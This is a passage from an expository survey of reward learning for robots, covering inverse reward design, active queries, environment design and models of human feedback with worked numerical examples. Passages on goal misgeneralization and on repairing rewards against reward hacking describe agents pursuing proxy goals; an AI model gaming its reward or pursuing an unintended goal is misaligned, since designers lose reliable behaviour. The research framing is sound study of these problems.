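Ratner and colleagues explain how hard it is to design a reward for an environment by the size of its feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards that produce the desired behaviour there. Suppose a slider sets the grass penalty from 0 to 10. In garden A, any penalty above 2 works, which is 80 percent of the slider. In garden B, any penalty below 6 works, which is 60 percent. A joint reward has to work in both gardens, so it must fall between 2 and 6, which is 40 percent. Independent design lets the designer choose a penalty for each garden separately, which is easier, and leaves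 the robot to find the overlap. If she made no mistakes, a joint reward would tell the robot just as much, so the benefit of independent design is that it saves effort and avoids errors.

Suppose a third garden has several routes, and the robot takes the right one only if the penalty is between 3 and 5. That is 20 percent of the slider, so the designer will probably need more attempts. Once she succeeds, the robot can discard 80 percent of the possible penalties, whereas garden A let it discard only 20 percent. The robot gains 2.3 bits of information from the third garden and 0.3 from garden A, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds.

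In a follow-up with 80 people, participants designing a separate reward for each environment spent longer on environments with small feasible sets, but small sets also led to lower regret in new environments. Regret was lowest when the sets and their overlap were both small, and highest when both were large. Independent design reduced regret significantly when the sets were large. When they were small, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant, because each environment was nearly as hard as the joint problem.

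The researchers also varied how many of the five terrains appeared in each grid, with another 80 people. Independent design had an advantage when three or four were present, most clearly in the ratings for ease of use. With all five, designers still had to weigh every terrain against the others, and with only two, the trade-off was trivial under either process.

A final group of 80 participants worked with three, five, seven or nine environments. Independent design led to lower regret and better ratings in every case, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five environments. Each extra environment adds work because it requires another reward.

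Across the follow-ups, independent design took 25.7 percent less time and led to 43.6 percent less regret. These gains are smaller than in the main studies and are probably a better guide to what a new project can expect. The original grids each contained only some of the terrains, the condition that suits the method best.

### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

Mindermann and colleagues keep a single training environment and ask the designer more questions about it. In their example, Alice designs an agent to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first penalizes only price, and the agent picks a $6 flight with a layover. When she adds a penalty for layovers, the agent picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants, so she stops there. Because she forgot to penalize overnight flights, the agent buys one the next time it shops.

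Alice's final reward shows only that the $7 flight was the best on offer. In active inverse reward design, the robot would next ask her to choose between two rewards that both ignore layovers. The robot would buy a $6 overnight flight under one and an $8 daytime flight under the other. Neither is the flight she wants most, but she chooses the reward that leads to the $8 flight, and the robot learns that she will pay extra to avoid flying at night.

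Several small questions can reveal more than one large one. Asking Alice to pick the best of four rewards has only four possible answers, while asking her to compare them in pairs can reveal which of the 24 possible orderings she prefers.

The robot chooses the question with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is how unsure the robot is of Alice's answer. The second is how unsure it would still be if it knew her true reward, because people sometimes answer at random. Suppose the robot has two equally likely hypotheses, and Alice would pick one reward 88 percent of the time under the first and the other reward 88 percent of the time under the second. The first term is 1 bit and the second is 0.53, so the robot can expect to gain 0.47 bits of information from her answer. If she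 would be indifferent between the two rewards under either hypothesis, both terms are 1 bit and the robot would learn nothing. A rule that used only the first term would rate these questions equally.

There are about 75 million ways to pick five rewards from a pool of 100, so checking every possible question takes too long. Instead, the robot builds a question one reward at a time, each time adding the reward that makes the question most informative. This worked as well as a search through 10,000 random questions.

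Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on flight shopping and on a grid in which the robot should approach hot objects and avoid cold ones. The designers were all simulated and followed the model the robot assumed. In one comparison, five answers to small, randomly chosen questions were enough to produce lower regret in new environments than 20 repetitions of ordinary inverse reward design. Larger questions did better at the start, when the robot still had to find out roughly what Alice wanted. Choosing questions actively instead of at random improved the results much further, and the robot often recovered the true reward completely.

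They also tried a version in which Alice sets the weights of a few features while the robot fixes the rest. Letting her set even one weight per question was effective. They assumed that she would answer a large question as accurately as a small one, but had not tested this with people.

Active inverse reward design requires less of the training environment than the original method does. The environment has to include an overnight flight for Alice to compare, but an overnight flight never has to be the best choice.

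### Letting the robot propose the next test

The robot can also look for an environment that would show its designer what she has left out of her reward. Engineers already write a reward, eventually come across a case where it fails, and revise it. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot tries to find such cases before deployment. After the designer writes each reward, the robot updates its posterior and proposes another environment. She then either writes a reward for that environment alone or revises her reward to work in all the environments so far.

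The robot proposes the environment M with the highest expected information gain:

gain(M) = H(w\* | rewards so far) − average of H(w\* | rewards so far and her reward for M)

This is the same quantity as in active inverse reward design, measured by the expected drop in uncertainty about the true reward instead of by uncertainty about the answer.

Suppose the robot can't tell whether the grass penalty is 2 or 50, as in the first garden of the introduction. If both are equally likely, another reward written for that garden would give the robot only 0.06 bits of information about the penalty. A reward for the second garden, where the way round the grass takes 24 steps and the two penalties lead to different routes, would give it almost exactly 1 bit. The robot would therefore propose the second garden, and the designer would correct her reward before the robot drove over the lawn.

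He and Dragan tested this on a simplified driving task, in which a car must merge into the leftmost lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward has six features, such as speed, control effort and distance from other cars. There were about 274,000 development environments, too many for a designer to check. To keep the computation manageable, the robot looked one round ahead and compared 64 randomly drawn environments, using 500 sampled rewards to represent its posterior. It also assumed that the designer's next reward would be the true one. Even with these simplifications, the robot took four minutes to propose an environment.

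With simulated designers, the method reduced regret in new environments faster than proposing random environments or the most crowded roads. The robot's proposals also exposed failures that the crowding measure missed, such as a crash under the current reward on a fairly empty road with two other cars.

### Fourteen experts without a true reward

He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for the driving behaviour they preferred. The experts had ten minutes to get used to the features and worked through four rounds with each way of choosing environments. Since nobody knew the experts' true rewards, the researchers couldn't calculate regret. They counted unwanted behaviour instead, using seven tests:

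- driving too fast
- driving too slowly or backwards
- accelerating or steering uncomfortably hard
- hitting another vehicle
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- entering the wrong lane

The information-gain method led to the fewest violations in new environments. Experts also rated how well the car drove in the environments each method proposed. By these ratings, the information-gain method was better at finding edge cases than the crowding measure.

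Some of the environments that the experts rated most highly as edge cases involved no violations, and in several of these the car narrowly avoided a collision. He and Dragan use this to argue against simply searching for environments with many violations, a common practice in industry. It is also a reason to be careful with their main result, which relies on a violation count. The count leaves out tailgating and near misses, and it gives a moment in the wrong lane the same weight as a moment of collision. A lower count is good evidence that the cars made fewer obvious mistakes, but weaker evidence that the rewards matched what each expert wanted.

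### Choosing by regret, by information, and by comparison

Choosing environments by information gain can waste the designer's time, because some uncertainty about a reward never affects what the robot should do. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) instead choose, from a set of environments, the one where the robot's best plan under its current posterior has the highest expected regret, and a person then demonstrates the task there. In their example, a maze has three goal squares, and the person always walks to the nearest. If the maze never changes, the robot doesn't learn about the other two. The paper proves that once the highest expected regret falls to zero, the average reward in the posterior leads to optimal behaviour in every environment in the set.

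*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* returns to information gain and gets better results. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate, then picks those that most reduce its remaining uncertainty. In a set of 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as plain cycling with 100. In a separate test with randomly generated environments, the same version had a worst-case loss of 0.126 across 1,000 new environments, against 0.165 for the regret-based method and 0.196 for cycling.

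The learner often picked mazes that nobody could solve. The model of the expert moves at random when it has nothing to gain, so its random movement shows that the reachable squares are all worth the same. A regret-based method tends to avoid such mazes, because a robot can't lose reward when none is available. A person in an impossible maze might stop moving, so it isn't clear that this part of the advantage would hold with human experts.

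Designers can also compare behaviours instead of writing rewards or giving demonstrations. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the robot samples several possible rewards from its posterior, plans the best route for each, and shows the person the most informative pair of routes. At the same time, it searches for the environment that makes the comparison most informative, for example by changing grass to gravel on a delivery route. In the paper's experiments, the robot learned more accurate rewards from fewer questions than with earlier methods, and people reported less mental effort. Users don't need to understand the reward weights to compare routes.

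### When the evidence conflicts

Multiplying probabilities works well if the model of the designer is right. If it isn't, the robot can become confident of something that none of the evidence supports. Suppose the designer of the two gardens reverses her earlier choices. She sends the robot across the grass in garden A, where going round it takes 2 extra steps, and round the grass in garden B, where that takes 6. No fixed grass penalty makes both choices right. Yet the posterior is the same as before, with 73 percent on a penalty of 4, although a designer with that penalty would have wanted the opposite in both gardens.

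This happens because the reversed choices still cross one square of grass in total and take four more steps. The penalty per step is the same under all three hypotheses, so the extra steps make each hypothesis less likely by the same factor, about 55. That factor cancels when the robot rescales the probabilities. The robot could notice the problem only by checking how unlikely the evidence was before rescaling.

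In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) studied what a robot should do when two inferred rewards disagree. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have said toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and keep giving in. At least one inference is wrong despite the robot's confidence in it, and the robot can't tell which. They argue that the robot should become less certain and keep its options open until it can ask.

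Averaging the two rewards would hide the disagreement between them. Suppose Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. She can fly for $1 in nine hours, $2 in five, $6 in two or $9 in one. Her statement favors the $9 flight, while her past purchases favor the $1 flight. If the robot averages the weights that Krasheninnikov and colleagues give for the two sources, it buys the $2 flight without asking. But each of the four flights is the best choice under some trade-off between price and time, so the robot should consider them all and check with her.

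Their method, multitask inverse reward design, works with behaviour instead of weights. The robot simulates some runs that follow one reward and some that follow the other, then infers a single reward that would explain the mixture. It repeats this with different proportions to get a range of candidates. Assuming a slightly random planner, Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any of these candidates is no worse, under the true reward, than following the worse of the two original rewards. This guarantee limits the damage from combining the sources, but the result can still be bad if both sources are bad.

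A small cooking simulation shows what the robot gives up for this guarantee. The robot can irreversibly turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. One reward gives 3 for cake and 0 for toast, the other gives the reverse, and both give 1 for pasta. Neither reward alone would lead the robot to make pasta, so under multitask inverse reward design it makes dough and waits. But if both 3s are mistakes, pasta is the best meal. Under a variant that allows for separate errors in each weight, the robot leaves the flour alone. The variant protects against more kinds of mistake, but the robot gets less done when the sources are right about what they agree on.

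In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the designer's written reward and add a correction learned from comparisons between pairs of runs, usually one from the robot's current behaviour and one from a safe reference policy. They train the correction to leave the written reward unchanged where a comparison agrees with it. They decide in advance to trust the comparison where the two conflict, and they favour lowering the rejected run's reward over raising the preferred run's because they think most faulty rewards are too generous.

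This could help with failures like the boat race, where the written reward already fails in training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that their benchmarks don't meet inverse reward design's assumption that behaviour in training is nearly optimal. On these benchmarks, with simulated preferences, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But someone has to supply the reference policy, and unlike inverse reward design, the method doesn't produce a posterior that the robot could use to judge when to be careful.

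### What the development environments leave out

The robot can choose its questions only from the environments it has. He and Dragan note that their method works best when the development environments include every scenario the robot will meet in deployment, and that otherwise it may still fail in ways nobody anticipated. Their experiments were designed to meet this condition. The deployment environments had the same two cars and two cones as the development environments, and the cars started from a narrower range of positions. The results therefore show how quickly a designer can find problems in the environments she has, but not how the car would handle a cyclist or a flooded road.

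*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives this limit a mathematical form. For a learner that watches demonstrations, the loss in a new environment is at most roughly

C / n + g × B²

Here n is the number of demonstrations, C depends mainly on how many independent parts of the reward the available environments can reveal, and B is an upper limit on the size of the true weights. The term g measures how much the best behaviour in the new environment depends on parts of the reward that no available environment reveals. Ten times as many demonstrations would cut the first term to about a tenth but leave the second unchanged. If none of the development environments contains lava, lava's weight contributes to the second term, which only a different set of environments can reduce.

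Even when the right cases are in the set, ordinary training can miss them if they are rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the example of a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that goes to the corner does almost as well in training as one that looks for the cheese. They prove that if the share of mazes that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall training tolerates, training can produce a mouse that pursues the corner. If training stops within 0.1 percent of the best possible score, one such maze in 10,000 may not be enough.

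Their remedy is to keep training on the mazes where the mouse's regret is highest, so that rare cases get more training. This assumes that those mazes are available and that the reward is reliable in them, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that written rewards may be wrong in such cases. Assisted reward design could help correct the reward, since the designer provides a new one when the method finds an unusual environment. Both methods still need the environment to exist first.

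One way around this is to ask people about situations that no environment has produced. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, have people compare imagined runs, each a list of feature totals. In a pandemic, someone might compare a few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. In one version, the system keeps every set of weights that fits the answers so far and asks about the pair of runs on which these sets disagree most. If one set puts the first run ahead by 3 points and another puts the second ahead by 5, the pair scores 8. If every set ranks the same run higher, the pair scores zero, however much the margins differ. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) also uses preference questions to narrow a region of feasible weights.

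With simulated preferences, the method learned as much from each answer as a method that compared real runs. Imagined runs can combine features in extreme ways that would be expensive or dangerous to try out, but they still contain only the features on the list. Assisted reward design has a procedure for extending that list, though someone has to think of the missing feature first. When the designer adds a feature, the robot infers the weights again from all her earlier rewards, with the new feature included. It can then propose an environment that contains the feature, such as lava, if the simulator can produce one.

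## The rug grid world: every human act read as a choice

People give evidence of what they want when they write rewards or answer questions, but also when they push a robot's arm away, switch the robot off or line up the shoes by the front door, whether or not they mean to. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed one model for all of these acts. The robot treats each act as a choice from a set of options and assumes that the person tends to pick options that lead to better robot behaviour.

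In the running example, a robot in a grid has to get past a rug to reach a goal. It doesn't know how much the person cares about three features: staying off the rug, keeping the rug clean and reaching the goal.

### Options and what they stand for

The model needs a choice set and a grounding function. The choice set, C, contains the options the person could have picked. These are explicit when the robot shows her two routes and asks which she prefers, but implicit when she switches the robot off, because the robot has to infer that she could have left it running. The grounding function, ψ, translates each option into robot behaviour, which is necessary because a reward can score behaviour but not a sentence or the press of a button.

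The probability that the person picks option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set, and β is the rationality parameter. If an option could stand for several routes, r(ψ(c)) is their average reward. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over rewards.

Suppose the robot is about to cross the rug and the person switches it off. Continuing would earn 2 points for the goal plus the weight of the rug, which may be −5 or 0. Switching it off counts as choosing the route so far and then standing still, which earns 0. With β = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

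| True rug weight | Reward for continuing | Reward for halting | Probability that she switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −3 | 0 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.119 |

If the two weights are equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability of −5 is 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.119), or 0.89. The robot stops at this rug and also learns something about the next one. If β were very large, her act would rule out every rug weight above −2, because with any of those weights the robot would have earned more by continuing.

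### A person who settles for good enough

Jeon and colleagues derive this formula from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning they pick an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best option by ε points on average. With three or more options, many sets of probabilities have the same average shortfall. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out set, because any other would add an assumption about the person.

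The task is then to maximise −Σ p(c) log p(c), on the conditions that the probabilities sum to 1 and that the average reward is the best reward minus ε. At the maximum,

log p(c) = β × r(ψ(c)) + constant

so p(c) is proportional to exp(β × r(ψ(c))). Here β is the multiplier that enforces the condition on the average reward, and each value of ε corresponds to one value of β. When the rug weight is −5, a person with β = 1 loses 0.14 points on average. One who loses a full point on average has β = 0.23, and one who loses 1.5 points is choosing at random, with β = 0.

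The β that corresponds to a given average loss depends on the options, though. When the rug weight is 0, halting and continuing differ by 2 points instead of 3, and an average loss of 0.14 points corresponds to β = 1.28. A robot that uses β = 1 for both hypotheses therefore assumes more than that the person has a fixed tolerance for loss. The derivation shows that the formula is the least committal guess for a robot that knows only the average size of the mistakes, not that people make random mistakes of this kind.

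### Nine acts and what they rule out

Jeon and colleagues fit much of the earlier work on learning rewards into this form. The table gives the main cases.

| Act | Options | Robot behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes shown | The route itself |
| Demonstration | Every route she could have shown | The route itself |
| Correction | Every push she could have given | The robot's route, bent smoothly through the new position |
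| Improvement | The robot's route and her better one | The route itself |
| Switching off | Off, or doing nothing | The route so far and then standing still, or the planned route |
| Language | Every instruction she could have given | Any route that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
| Reward or punishment | Reward, or punishment | The robot's route, or the route she expected |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | Any past human behaviour that ends in that state |
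| Written reward | Every proxy she could have written | What the robot does under that proxy in the training environment |

In the rug world, suppose the robot shows the person two routes to the goal and she picks the one that avoids the rug. If she never makes mistakes, her choice rules out every reward that makes crossing the rug a good thing. The robot learns nothing about the goal, since both routes end there. A demonstration of the same route rules out more rewards, because she could have shown a route that never reached the goal or one that grazed the rug. The robot therefore learns both that reaching the goal isn't bad and that dirtying the rug isn't good. From a correction, the robot learns much the same about the rug but nothing about the goal, because every route she could bend its path into still ends there.

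An act can be stronger evidence when the person gives something up to do it. In the earlier example, suppose she chooses between the rug route and an equally quick route round the rug. She picks the way round 99.3 percent of the time if the rug weight is −5 and half the time if it is 0, so picking it raises the probability of −5 only to 67 percent. Switching off raised it to 89 percent, because someone who didn't mind the rug would rarely give up the goal to protect it.

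Applied to language, the model leads to the same pragmatic reasoning as in the red apples example. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so.

The state of a room can be evidence of what people want, even if the robot never saw anyone act. If a rug lies on the short route to a goal and shows no sign of being walked on, people have probably been walking around it. Jeon and colleagues find that the robot can learn as much about the rug from this inference as from a correction or an instruction. But the inference depends on what the robot assumes about the past, because the rug could also be clean because someone vacuumed it that morning.

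Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded a learner for doing better than they expected and punished it for doing worse. A punishment therefore rules out reward functions under which the robot's route was better than the one the person expected, but the route may still have been fairly good.

Inverse reward design is the last row of the table. Putting its options into the general formula gives the likelihood used in Lavaland. A written reward rules out any true reward under which another proxy would have worked better in training.

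The same method can cover acts nobody has studied yet. For example, Jeon and colleagues imagine asking a person to mark the best stretch of a route. The options would be all stretches of the same length, and each stretch would stand for itself.

### Combining acts and choosing what to ask for

The robot can combine different acts the way it combines several written rewards, by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose the person switches the robot off at the rug and later picks the path around it in the comparison. Together, the two acts raise the probability of a rug weight of −5 to 94 percent.

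Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 possible sets of weights for these three features. A proxy with equal weights produced the right movement in two training environments, but so did many other sets, and some of them brought the arm too close to the person or the table in two test environments. An improved trajectory ruled out some of these sets. After one comparison, every remaining set produced the right movement in all four environments. The feedback followed a known true reward, so the example shows how different human acts can complement each other, but not how reliably people would give such feedback.

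The robot can also decide which kind of feedback to request by comparing expected information gain, the measure Mindermann and colleagues used to choose questions. Jeon and colleagues tested a simplified version in eight grids with coloured squares, four for learning and four for testing, and averaged the results over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for settling details. Using both produced less regret than demonstrations alone and took fewer rounds than comparisons alone. Their rule scored a demonstration by the average size of the set of rewards it would leave possible and a comparison by the worst case, which somewhat favoured demonstrations.

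In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most and emergency stops least, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most. A demonstration shows that one route is better than many others, but no number of demonstrations shows which of two bad routes is worse. An emergency stop compares a route only with its own beginning. Comparisons can eventually rank every pair of routes, which may matter in a new environment where the best route is blocked.

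They also proved that unlimited feedback of any kind can leave the reward uncertain if it all comes from one environment. For example, if no training route crosses lava, the weight of lava in the reward can remain unknown. They therefore choose environments that reveal different parts of the reward, then choose feedback within them. In a simple grid world, rewards taught this way led to zero regret in environments the learner had not seen, and in a grid with lava the regret was close to zero. Spreading the same amount of feedback at random did worse in both.

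The best kind of feedback still depends on the task. When Larian and colleagues chose feedback at random in the lava grid, emergency stops worked better than comparisons. Stops tended to come just before the robot entered lava, while two random routes seldom differed in how much lava they touched. All these results assume a teacher who knows the true reward and makes no mistakes.

### What a person reveals by reaching for the switch

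Multiplying probabilities leaves out some evidence when the person can choose how to respond. Someone who switches a robot off when she could easily have corrected its route has shown that she prefers halting to anything a correction could achieve. Jeon and colleagues call the choice of feedback type a meta-choice and apply their formula to it too. The person first picks a type, with a probability that depends on the average reward of the acts she would then choose, and then picks an act of that type. A separate rationality parameter, β₀, measures how well she picks the type.

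Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the goal is worth 2 points or nothing, and the person pushes it onto a route round the rug. The robot can't learn the goal's value from the push alone, because every corrected route ends at the goal. But if she could also have switched the robot off, she chose not to give up the goal. With β₀ = 1, she would correct the robot 88 percent of the time if the goal were worth 2 and half the time if it were worth nothing. If the two values were equally likely beforehand, her correction raises the probability that the goal is worth 2 from 50 to 64 percent.

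Jeon and colleagues tested this with simulated people in a lava grid. Switching the robot off was the best response on one map, where every possible correction led through lava, while a correction was better on the other. A robot that accounted for the unused option had less regret in new environments than one that ignored it, and its advantage grew with β₀.

The extra inference does harm when people don't choose their feedback this carefully. If the simulated person picked the type at random and the robot assumed she had chosen it well, its beliefs were badly off and its expected regret was high. If she chose with at least moderate care, misjudging that level of care (β₀) distorted the robot's beliefs much less. Jeon and colleagues therefore advise dropping the assumption for people who seem poor at choosing between types. They also suggest adding effort to the model, since a person might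 press the switch because it is nearer than the robot's arm. This would give the robot another quantity to estimate.

### When the robot is wrong about the options

The robot usually has to guess the choice set. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed the cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

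If a person does something outside the assumed choice set, the robot can detect that its assumption is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues studied mistakes that the robot can't detect this way. In four grids with lava, a simulated person demonstrated the best route in her choice set while the robot assumed a different set. The researchers measured regret relative to a robot with the correct set, so negative regret means the mistake happened to help.

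| Was the best route open to the person? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.228 |
| No | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The first two results cancel exactly because, if the person would demonstrate the same route from either set, swapping the two sets turns every loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is then zero, provided each pairing of sets is as likely as its reverse. Individual mistakes can still cause large losses.

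The last row is much worse, mostly because of a few extreme cases. The median regret was zero and the highest was 24.7. The most extreme cases occur when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot assumes she had. Suppose she knows of only two routes across the rug, one over five squares and one over six, and she chooses five. The robot assumes that she chose from routes over five, one and zero squares. If the rug weight is equally likely to be −1 or +1 and β = 1, the robot becomes 99.5 percent sure that she likes having it on the rug. If it had used her actual options, it would have been 73 percent sure that she doesn't.

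Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because this makes the most harmful kind of mistake less likely. A larger set doesn't always help much. If the robot in the example adds the six-square route to its set, it is still 98 percent sure of the wrong answer, because it still believes she rejected better routes.

In a test of a more realistic mistake, the simulated person took the word "goal" to mean that every demonstration had to end there, so she never considered a route that avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed she had considered and rejected it. Its regret was 0.666, even though it was wrong about only one route.

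Freedman and colleagues tested only demonstrations, but the problem applies to written rewards too. Suppose a robot with muddy wheels crosses the rug in training, and the designer never thinks to penalise dirt. A robot that assumes she considered a penalty will take the missing penalty as evidence that she doesn't mind dirt. Alice's robot avoided this mistake with lava only because there was no lava in training. An overlooked feature can do more harm if it was present in training, because inverse reward design then treats the oversight as a deliberate choice.

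### People who act and people who teach

The robot also has to guess what the person is trying to do. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan call a person literal if she does what is best for the task, and pedagogic if she chooses actions that teach the robot her objective. They also call a robot literal if it assumes the person is literal. This robot still infers a reward from her actions, unlike the literal robot in Lavaland.

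In one example, a person can reach a goal over grass or pavement, and the robot has to infer whether walking on grass is acceptable. If it is, a literal person takes either path equally often, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the person walks on the pavement, a robot that assumes she is literal concludes that grass is forbidden with probability two-thirds. A robot that assumes she is pedagogic concludes this with certainty, because a pedagogic person would have taken the grass if it were allowed. That certainty is unjustified if she wasn't trying to teach.

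Milli and Dragan prove that, in any task where person and robot share the same payoff, a robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal person does at least as well as one that mistakes a literal person for a teacher. By definition, a teacher does at least as well as a literal person when the robot expects a literal one. When the person is literal, the robot does at least as well by expecting a literal person as by expecting a teacher. The proof also covers further levels of reasoning. A designer who knows that her robot uses inverse reward design might write her reward with that inference in mind, but if the robot isn't sure whether she did, it is safer to assume she didn't.

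They checked this with data from 60 people who had walked through coloured grids in an earlier experiment. Reaching the goal earned people 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points per step. One group earned money only for their own points. The other also earned money for the points of a learner who would see their route, and often visited several safe colours or looped over safe tiles to show that these were harmless.

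As the proof predicts, the robot did significantly worse when it expected teaching from people who were only acting than when it expected only acting from people who were teaching. More surprisingly, expecting teaching didn't help the robot infer the reward even when people were trying to teach. It did slightly worse, though not significantly so. Part of the reason was that people varied. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of the people who were only acting, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of those asked to teach. In simulations that included this variation, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 percent but was still higher than the literal robot's, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

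A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' routes much better than either did alone, but it didn't improve the robot's inferences. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show how this can happen. Of three possible actions, one occurs only with the first objective, one only with the second, and one with both. A model can improve its predictions by getting the frequency of the second action right, but that action already identifies the objective. The robot needs an accurate account of the ambiguous third action. In their example, the model that makes the observed actions four times as likely is worse for inferring objectives. Testing a model of people by how well it predicts their behaviour can therefore lead to the wrong choice of model.

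### Larger experiments with several kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues worked with small grids and one robot arm. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and highway driving. The six kinds were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of how good a kind of situation is, and comparisons between such descriptions. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. Descriptions generally worked best and were robust to noise, though they would be hard to collect from people. The simulation produced each description by averaging the true reward over a cluster of similar situations, which probably gave descriptions an advantage.

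Metz and colleagues then trained one reward model for each kind of feedback and averaged the models' predictions. For a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the average did as well as the best single model. For a walking robot, it did no better than a typical single model and sometimes did worse.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) instead infers a single reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together. Each kind of feedback has its own likelihood, as in Jeon and colleagues' model, but a neural network approximates the posterior so that the method can handle larger tasks. The table compares MAVRL with averaging separate models, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the result of training on the true reward.

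| Task | Separate models averaged | One reward inferred jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with sparse rewards | 94.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a cliff | 54.9 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 47.3 | 95.3 |
| Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game | 59.9 | 93.5 |

Separately trained models can put their rewards on different scales, so averaging them may have little meaning. Joint inference avoids this problem, but more kinds of feedback aren't always better. In Lunar Lander, demonstrations alone scored 115.7. The combined method also received more feedback in total than any method using a single kind. When Baur and colleagues fixed the total amount of feedback, combinations matched or beat the best single kind in the control tasks, but in the grids one informative kind often did better than a mixture.

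They also tested what happens when the robot has the wrong idea of how people make mistakes. In the cliff and sparse grids, a robot using all four kinds of feedback kept at least 90 percent of its performance if it misjudged the noise in comparisons, ratings or stops. With only one kind, a similar error could reduce its performance by up to 90 percent. But when the robot with all four kinds overestimated how reliable the demonstrator was, it kept only 38 to 50 percent, about the same as when it misjudged all four at once. Each demonstration contributes a probability for every action along the route, so a wrong assumption about the demonstrator can outweigh the other evidence.

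Both teams simulated all of their feedback, and their simulated people mostly made random errors. Baur and colleagues leave feedback from real people to future work. Real people's judgments may be biased, inconsistent or dependent on context.

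## Separating what a designer wants from the mistakes a designer makes

A robot that learns from people needs a model of the mistakes they make. Inverse reward design and the reward-rational model both assume that people make mistakes at random, and make fewer when more is at stake. But many human mistakes follow a pattern, and ideally a robot could learn that pattern from the same behaviour it uses to infer what people want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone can't determine both what people want and how they make mistakes.

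### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which is a rule for turning any reward into behaviour. The planner contains all of her skill and biases. To make the robot's task as easy as they can, they tell it what she would do in every possible state. The robot then has to work out which planner and which reward produced that behaviour.

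Suppose a person always walks round a lawn, and R is a reward that gives 1 point for each action she in fact takes and 0 for any other. Three very different people would act this way:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | R |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −R |
| Walks round the lawn whatever the reward | Zero for everything |

The third planner fits any other reward equally well, so the designer's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward. Further observation can't help, because the robot already predicts everything she does. When the robot could assume she was competent, it could at least learn more by moving her to another garden. Armstrong and Mindermann also adapt a result about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible.

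The rewards can be opposite even when neither planner is strange. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and must call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold those cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds them. Watching her play when she knows his cards would help, but an observer could interpret her choices only by already assuming a good deal about how people pursue their goals.

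### Why simplicity doesn't single out the intended pair

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the person's behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the behaviour itself.

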